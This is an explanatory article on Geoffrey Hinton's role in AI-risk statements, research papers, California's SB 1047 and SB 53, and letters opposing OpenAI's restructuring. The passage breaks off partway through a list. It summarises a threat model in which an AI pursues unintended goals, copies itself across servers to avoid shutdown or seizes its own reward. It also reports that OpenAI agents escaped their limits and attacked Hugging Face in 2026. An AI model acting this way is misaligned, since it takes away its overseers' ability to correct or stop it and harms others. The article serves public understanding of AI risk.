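# Geoffrey Hinton's signatures on AI risk statements, open letters and policy efforts

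## The extinction statement of 2023 and the superintelligence statement of 2025

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He spent decades working on artificial neural networks, layered computer models that loosely imitate the brain, long before they became the basis of chatbots and image recognition. For that work he received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and later a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as Callaway (2026) notes in *Geoffrey Hinton*. In May 2023 he left Google after more than a decade. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, reports that Hinton said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it might affect the company. His signature gives an open letter a lot of authority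 because he helped to invent the technology, only Bengio rivals him in citations among computer scientists, and he gave up an industry post to speak.

Hinton did not sign the first famous letter of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak signed. Hinton told CNN (2023) that he had not, because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't." He called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in an interview with Reuters, and on 5 May he tweeted that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, he granted that stopping might be rational, but thought it naive to expect it while Google competes with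 Microsoft and the United States with China.

### One sentence, more than 350 names

Less than four weeks after that tweet, Hinton signed a 22-word statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

CAIS wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that the statement was meant to open up discussion, since people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. A view is common knowledge when people hold it and also know that the others hold it. A researcher who privately worries about extinction has a reason to keep quiet if they assume colleagues would laugh, and a public list of colleagues who share the worry removes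 that reason.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of publication, according to the New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also lists among the signatories the people who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. CAIS checked signatures by email or personal contact. LeCun, who then worked at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and neither did Meta's leaders.

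Hinton's name comes first on CAIS's list of signatories, ahead of Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The list is not alphabetical, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, comes fiftieth. It appears to be ordered by prominence, which would mean that the organisers thought Hinton's name the most persuasive one they had. There is no sign that he co-wrote the statement. CAIS names no drafter, and its press release presents him only as a signatory.

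The sentence also contains no measures for reducing the risk. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) pointed out that it leaves open what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them and who should do it. A separate CAIS newsletter explained the risks by going through Bengio's reasoning. In his account, a malicious person might order an AI to do harm, people might state a goal badly, an AI might adopt harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless goal, or something like natural selection might favour systems that act selfishly.

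Hinton's own illustrations are similar. In a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic*, summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to make the world better to live in. Hinton did not find this very reassuring, because he thinks present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they are given, with human well-being second at best.

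The 2023 statement proposed no policy measures, which probably made the coalition possible. Altman could sign it even though he had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned AI rules (he later partly withdrew the threat), and so could Hinton, who thought a pause unrealistic. Hinton's signature is therefore good evidence of how seriously he took the risk in May 2023, but almost no evidence of what he wanted governments to do. The first detailed proposals to carry his name came a year later, in a paper in *Science*.

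### Marketing, or a distraction?

Some critics saw the 2023 statement as marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted a column that Brian Merchant had written in March, before the statement was published. Merchant's argument was that "apocalyptic doomsaying" helps an executive like Altman to sell AI, because it implies that the product is powerful. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested a political motive. He noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had previously asked for regulation and then gained a say in the rules lawmakers wrote.

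*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, disputes each step of the hype argument. It accepts that talk of extinction and investment in AI rose together, but offers a simpler explanation than marketing: ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and faster development then made more people worry. It also concedes part of Kantrowitz's point, that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could well draw attention away from current harms.

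The objection that the statement was marketing seems fair for some signatories. It fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, because Hinton had just left the company whose products he would have been promoting, and Bengio had signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to the labs' most important work. A motive for saying something also doesn't make it false. A narrower objection still holds, which is that the statement proposed no measures, so companies could show concern without giving anything up.

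The other objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Critics made it against Hinton personally before the CAIS statement appeared. Fortune (2023) reported worries that hype about superhuman machines was distracting from efforts to add safeguards to existing products. It also reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade at the company. In June the editors of *Nature* made the same objection. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs risks, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Hendrycks had already answered in the CAIS press release that society has to deal with both immediate and future risks.

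That answer is about what people ought to do. The best test so far of whether they can in fact worry about both is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), published in PNAS. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of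 causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

The extinction headlines led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe (estimated effects of 0.28 and 0.25 on five-point scales). If the distraction hypothesis were right, those readers should also have cared less about immediate harms. These are the estimates for concern about immediate harms. The last column gives the adjusted P value, where a value under 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

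| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. It narrowly misses statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The one clearly significant result is in the opposite direction. Participants in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

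This is decent evidence about individuals but not about institutions, and even for individuals, five headlines in one sitting are limited exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the result weighs against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Because ministers have limited legislative time and foundations have limited budgets, institutions could still be distracted even if every voter can worry about two things at once.

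### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released a short *Statement on Superintelligence*, and this time Hinton signed. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, and BetaKit, in *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, both name him among the signatories. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in".

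Unlike the 2023 sentence, the 2025 statement is a demand, but it lacks detail. It doesn't specify who would impose the ban, who would judge that scientists agree, how anyone would measure public buy-in, or how an inspector would tell a system on the way to superintelligence from an ordinary strong model. Nolan describes it as a call on the leading labs to halt, but governments normally enact prohibitions, and many governments would have to act to bind every competitor.

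The 2025 list is much more mixed than the 2023 one. Besides Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, it includes the strategist and Trump ally Steve Bannon, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. BetaKit counted more than 1,500 signatures soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute has since put the total at 134,015. A total that large reflects popular support, whereas the CAIS list of 2023 mainly showed support among experts.

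In a poll FLI released alongside the letter, 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95% includes everyone who gave any other answer, and the 64% is more relevant to the statement.

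On the question of what to stop, Hinton could consistently refuse to sign the pause letter and sign the 2025 statement. The pause would have halted the next generation of general models when Hinton wanted development to continue for its benefits. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence, so a person can support it and still want better medical AI. In the preamble, FLI writes favorably of AI tools that could bring health and prosperity.

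The two positions are harder to reconcile on feasibility. In 2023 Hinton said he had not signed the pause letter because China would carry on, and China could carry on towards superintelligence too. A defender might answer that the pause relied on labs to volunteer, whereas a prohibition could bind everyone. But around the time he left Google, Hinton also doubted that global regulation was possible, because nobody could tell whether a company or country was working on the technology in secret, as they can with work on nuclear weapons. Another defence is that signing expresses what ought to happen, whatever the odds, but that would have been an equally good reason to sign the March 2023 letter.

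More likely, Hinton gave the China argument less weight as time went on. In 2023 a very similar thought had been his reason for not signing. By November 2026, Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he was glad to hear Anthropic warn of the dangers but was not convinced that the company should press on in case China gets there first.

### "Enough predictions"

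Neither statement contains a probability, but Hinton has given one in interviews, a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, attacked that estimate in September 2026 on Ezra Klein's podcast, as *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) recounts. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang said, adding that a claim doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it. He called such predictions hurtful, since they might scare young people out of going to college, and said AI doomers had a horrible track record. Scribner describes the estimate as one of societal collapse, which is much less severe than extinction. Hinton had been explicit about extinction that same month, when he told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm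 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Huang is right that the number isn't based on a calculation, as Hinton had already said. In August he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". In September he told ABC Radio in Australia that the honest range is from somewhere above 1% to somewhere below 99% (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

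Hinton answered Huang in a *Guardian* interview published on 13 October 2026, the day he also signed an open letter on containing AI models that can hack. He said that he was not predicting anything specific and only meant to point to a serious risk, since nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He added that AI agents going rogue and working out how to communicate with one another had sounded like science fiction a few years earlier, "and it's all happened". The *Guardian* noted alongside this that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

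The bus comparison is effective, but it assumes the 10% figure that Huang disputes. A better defence would use Hinton's whole range, because most people would also avoid a bus with a 1% chance of crashing. The case for caution then doesn't depend on where in that range the true risk lies. To refute it, Huang would have to show that the risk is far below 1%, and calling the estimate unscientific shows only that nobody knows the risk. The rogue agents are a fair reply to the charge that every prediction has failed, though a break-in at an AI company falls far short of extinction.

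Hinton's position on the pace of AI development has shifted considerably since his "utterly unrealistic" remark. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow its improvement of AI capabilities. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, then agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Hinton called the warning sensible. He told ABC Radio that nobody knows whether people can keep control of systems more intelligent than themselves, and that it would be foolish to build such systems until someone solves that problem. This view is close to the first condition of the superintelligence statement.

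Hinton doesn't want to leave the slowdown to the companies. After a closed briefing for senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. A week later, in the *Atlantic* interview, he described the labs' own calls to slow down as better than nothing but not good enough, and said that government must have independent evaluators to test models. He compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, which is slightly at odds with his support for Amodei. Perhaps he means that rules should govern AI in general while the race to superintelligence slows, but he has not said this explicitly. In November, Kennedy asked whether AI might really exterminate humanity. Hinton saw "a significant chance of that" but said that people could still do a lot to prevent it. He complained that they were putting far too little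 effort into working out "how we can share the planet with a super-intelligent AI".

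## The Science paper of 2024 and California's bill SB 1047

Hinton's first detailed policy proposals came in a paper with Bengio and others. The first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, appeared in October 2023, and *Science* published the final text, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024. TIME counted 24 authors at the first release, and the final list has 25, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four scholars at Chinese universities, among them Andrew Yao, China's first Turing Award winner.

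Hinton is the second listed author, after Bengio. As a co-author, he shares responsibility for the whole argument, which he would not if he had only signed it, though it is unclear how much he drafted. The University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), lists the last two authors, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, as contacts, so they probably did much of the organising.

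### From rapid progress to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues write that each year, spending on training the strongest models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates imply roughly tenfold annual growth in effective training effort. Tech companies also had enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Bengio and colleagues see no reason why progress should stop at human level and ask readers to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people across many critical domains within this decade or the next.

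Such systems could be dangerous even if their developers mean well. The reward signal used in training usually captures only part of what developers want, and training data never covers every situation, so a system may end up pursuing a goal that nobody intended. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it could gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. People would then lose control of the system, meaning they could no longer correct, restrain or shut it down. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" adds that people could also hand over control gradually, without any scheming by AI, because a company or army that pays people to check its AI's decisions may lose to a rival that doesn't.

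"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says that reliably safe AI needs breakthroughs in overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing output, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding how they reach decisions, and representing the values of the many populations they affect. It also says that researchers need to prepare for failures known mainly from theory and lab experiments, such as a system that seizes control of its own reward. Regulators need better tests of what models can do and are inclined to do, methods for assessing risk in society at large, and defences for when safety measures fail.

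An estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on major tech companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. This is probably the paper's least enforceable demand, because much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and a company could relabel a lot of ordinary engineering as safety.

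### Rules that wait for capabilities

The paper's main governance proposal is for governments to write strict requirements in advance, which would take effect automatically once AI reached set capabilities and relax if progress turned out to be slow. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can support the same law, because anyone who expects slow progress also expects the strict rules not to take effect.

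A trigger is only useful if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Bengio and colleagues concede that current tests can't do this reliably. A test may show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a model that fails the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. Their answer is to make developers carry the burden of proof. As in aviation, a company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits and that its system won't cross certain red lines. (Scientists meeting in Beijing had agreed on a list of red lines two months before the paper came out.)

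To keep regulators informed, the paper's proposals also include incident reporting, whistleblower protections, monitoring of supercomputers, and on-site access for outside auditors to a model's inner workings from the start of development. Developers would be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Under the proposals, governments should also be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Such a halt would apply only to particular systems because of what they could do, unlike the pause that Hinton had called unrealistic.

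### Hinton's 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

The 2024 *Science* paper mentioned only briefly that AI was speeding up AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) devoted a whole paper to the subject, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, in which they ask whether AI that does AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, who is listed fifth, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic. Seven of the 22 had also worked on the *Science* paper. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they all wrote in a personal capacity. None of them lists a Chinese institution, although the paper calls for international agreements.

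The evidence that automation is under way is fairly strong. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. It is much less certain that this will feed on itself. Chan and colleagues model it with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation AI does all the labour, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

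Estimates from past data on three subfields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

That is a dramatic conclusion to draw from three rough estimates. In two of the subfields, the 90% interval for r extends below 1, where progress would fade instead of accelerating. The data also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from the added computing power. The researchers acknowledge both problems, and Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports their view that an explosion is far from certain. They argue for acting now because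 preparations would come too late once an explosion had begun. Hinton made a modest claim on X on 3 October. He wrote that the idea is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon, as Dong Jing reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

Several of the proposals go beyond those of 2024:

- Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour.
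- Independent auditors would be embedded in certain companies, on the model of nuclear regulation, and outside evaluators might test systems before a company used them internally.
- Regulators could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's institute, describes as a "speed limit".
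- Data centres would develop ways to pause particular AI research workloads, and some automated research would have to run on networks cut off from the internet.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the *Science* paper, mostly says that governments must or should do things. Chan and colleagues mostly write that policymakers "should consider" them, and they leave out the one-third demand. Perhaps these changes were needed to get scientists from the leading labs as co-authors.

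### What SB 1047 would have required

Meanwhile, California had tried to turn some of the 2024 ideas into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of CAIS.

Until 2027 the bill would have applied to an AI model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the bill text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold after that, but not the dollar amount. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told TIME in June 2024 that no existing system would be covered.

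The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by an AI that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

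Lawmakers softened the bill considerably. An early version relied on developers being able to reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model, according to a California State Senate analysis. The final standard was reasonable care, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Guide to SB 1047* as the default in common law. An earlier draft also put a new Frontier Model Division in charge of oversight, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but lawmakers removed it from the final bill.

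SB 1047 applies, for example, to a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations that would cost $150 million at average cloud prices, because both figures exceed the bill's thresholds. If the same run cost $90 million, the bill would not apply, however capable the model. Before training starts, the developer must secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer must also put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted version of the protocol, and give the Attorney General access to the full one.

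After training a model, the developer would have to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would have to keep the results for as long as the model is available plus five years, according to Inside Global Tech. If the tests showed, for example, that the model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer would add safeguards and test again. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could keep training and evaluating the model, but *SB 1047* would forbid releasing it or using it commercially. Otherwise, the developer could release it without anyone's permission. From 2026, the developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, and it would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

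If the developer skipped the tests and someone used the model to cause a $600 million blackout, only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's safety provisions, which gave victims no new right to do so. The civil penalty could reach 10% of the computing cost of training ($15 million here) for a first violation and 30% ($45 million) for a later one. These penalties are small compared with the cost of the blackout, but the Attorney General could also seek damages.

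The table sets the *Science* paper's main proposals beside SB 1047 and SB 53, the law that California passed a year later.

| Proposal in the 2024 paper | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules triggered by capabilities | No, by computing power and cost | No, by computing power, with more duties for large companies |
| Safety case from the developer | Partly: a written protocol and reasonable care | Partly: a published framework that the company must follow |
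| Outside auditors | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of supercomputers | Partly: operators had to identify large customers | No |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Yes, through the Attorney General | No, only fines for breaking the law's own rules |
| Licences for the most capable systems | No | No |
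| One-third of R&D budgets for safety | No | No |

### "The bare minimum"

On 7 August 2024 Hinton and Bengio wrote to California's leaders with Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. Their letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing, required no permission, relied on companies' own risk assessments and did not even make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. This was a concession by Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who had asked for much more in the *Science* paper three months earlier.

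Part of the letter's reasoning is weak. Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction, and the four professors replied that companies should then have no issue with being accountable for them. But compliance costs money even when the danger is imaginary. Their better argument is that companies with huge incentives to cut corners shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether they have been careful enough.

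Hinton also gave the campaign a statement, which Wiener's office reprinted in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said he was still passionate about AI's potential in science and medicine but wanted "legislation with real teeth", and that California was a natural place to start. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and Fortune (2024) reported the vote that day as 41 to 9. On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* lists Hinton, who used to work at Google, among the signatories. Lawmakers had amended the bill after the August letter, so this second signature is better evidence than the first that he accepted the weaker final text.

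### The opposition and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage open-source releases, hurt university research and do nothing about bias or deepfakes. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They thought tests for extreme harms were too immature to write into law, and that the bill neglected harms AI was already causing. OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

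The supporters had good replies on innovation. Few start-ups can spend $100 million on one training run, and the largest developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Companies couldn't avoid the bill by moving, because it covered anyone doing business in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy. In a commentary for Fortune, Bengio (2024) agreed with Li that federal rules would be better but wrote that Congress was gridlocked.

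Concerns about open source were harder to answer. Bengio noted that the shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's own control, and *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's supporters, explains that developers could still release covered models openly after testing. But anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a developer with a dangerous model might have had no way to show reasonable care. Bengio more or less accepted this. He wrote that compliance would not be a box-checking exercise for much more advanced open models, and that nobody can recall a model after its release. Li was probably right that the bill would have restricted some open releases, and the main disagreement was over whether that would be bad.

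The members of Congress also had a point about testing, since Hinton and his co-authors had written in *Science* that tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities. They concluded that developers should bear the burden of proof, while the members of Congress concluded that the law should wait.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted regulation based on empirical study of how AI was developing. Wiener complained that Newsom was criticising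 the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

The *Science* paper offers some support to each side. It calls for the closest scrutiny of the few most powerful systems, because these would have the most hazardous capabilities. But if training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, and with 1.6 × 10²⁵ the year after that. Equally capable models would soon fall below the thresholds. This seems a good reason to update the thresholds regularly or use capabilities instead, but a weaker reason to have no law.

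### Two bills in 2025

The next Californian bill Hinton endorsed, SB 813, was very different. The nonprofit Fathom (2025) published a letter dated 17 April 2025 that lists him first among 21 supporters of the bill. Under SB 813, the Attorney General would accredit independent expert organisations, which would write safety standards and assess developers against them. Participation would be "entirely voluntary" for developers, and those that joined would receive certain legal protections.

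This is hard to reconcile with the letter of August 2024, in which Hinton warned against relying on voluntary commitments, and with the *Science* paper, which proposed using liability to make companies careful. In SB 813's favour, independent experts would have set the standards, whereas SB 1047 left much of the judgement to the developers. The signatories also wrote that they might disagree about what further policies were needed, so their letter doesn't show that Hinton had given up on mandatory rules. SB 813 did not become law in 2025.

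Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new bill drew on a report about regulating frontier models that Newsom had requested after the veto from a group of experts whose leaders included Li. It keeps SB 1047's 10²⁶ threshold, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster, but it mostly requires companies to disclose information. It drops the requirement that they exercise reasonable care to prevent critical harms and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. It caps fines at $1 million per violation.

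Staff of a California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier draft would only require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 had required them to keep that ability. According to another Assembly analysis, later amendments gave developers with less than $500 million in revenue lighter reporting duties and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

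SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. Hinton and his co-authors on the 2026 paper cite it among the current rules that either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure.

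## The letters against OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so its directors had a legal duty to serve its stated purpose, which was unusual for an AI company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. Hinton backed a court filing against the plan that month and signed two open letters about it in 2025.

### A charity in control of a company

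OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation give its purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not "the private gain of any person". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though OpenAI defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, but by 2019 OpenAI thought it would need billions for computing power and staff. It set up a for-profit subsidiary, under the nonprofit board's control, that could take investors' money.

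The subsidiary also capped what investors could earn. Under a cap of 20 times the investment, for example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $200 million, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. The multiple here is invented because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its latest caps. Such a cap would hardly matter in most start-ups, but OpenAI expected that AGI might create far more value than any existing company, in which case nearly all of it would go to the nonprofit.

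Under the December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* explains that the board decides how much weight to give each. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science.

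OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was that it had to compete for money and staff. It told a federal court that all its significant competitors could offer conventional shares. In its latest funding rounds, investors had insisted on terms that would free them from some commitments, or return their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. OpenAI also promised that the change would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. This is a serious argument, because a nonprofit doesn't control much if nobody wants to fund its lab or work there, and OpenAI's Charter, the principles it published for carrying out its mission, says that a group needs to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turns out.

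### Whistleblowers and a court filing

Hinton had sided with critics inside OpenAI before the plan came out. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid staff to criticise them over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter but were not among its signatories. The employees wrote that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that special governance structures do not change this enough. Less than a year later Hinton was defending one of those structures, which is consistent with his endorsement if he thought the structure insufficient but still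 worth having.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was by then suing the company. In late December 2024 Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, asked the court to accept a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. Hinton, who was not a party to the case, backed the filing in a statement that Encode released with it. He said that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it tear all this up when it became inconvenient would send a very bad message to others in the field. The judge refused to block the conversion in March 2025, but the lawsuit went to trial in 2026.

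### "Not for Private Gain"

The open letter Not For Private Gain, dated 17 April 2025, was a more direct attempt to stop the plan. It was addressed to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI keeps its charitable assets, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both can enforce a charity's legal duties. The letter lists 35 people and two organisations as signatories, including Hinton, Russell, Lessig, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and ten former OpenAI employees. Bengio is not listed, although some press reports named him. Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised Hinton's silence at Google, also signed. She and Hinton may both have been able to sign because the letter's argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is.

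The signatories argue from the Articles that OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well for humanity, and that building AGI is only one means to that end. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same point in 2019: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware ruling, people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. A deal that clearly threatens that purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. OpenAI would therefore have to show that giving up control was good for the mission, not just for OpenAI.

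According to the letter, the plan put six safeguards at risk:

1. Profit comes second to the charitable purpose.
2. OpenAI's leaders have a legal duty to advance that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce.
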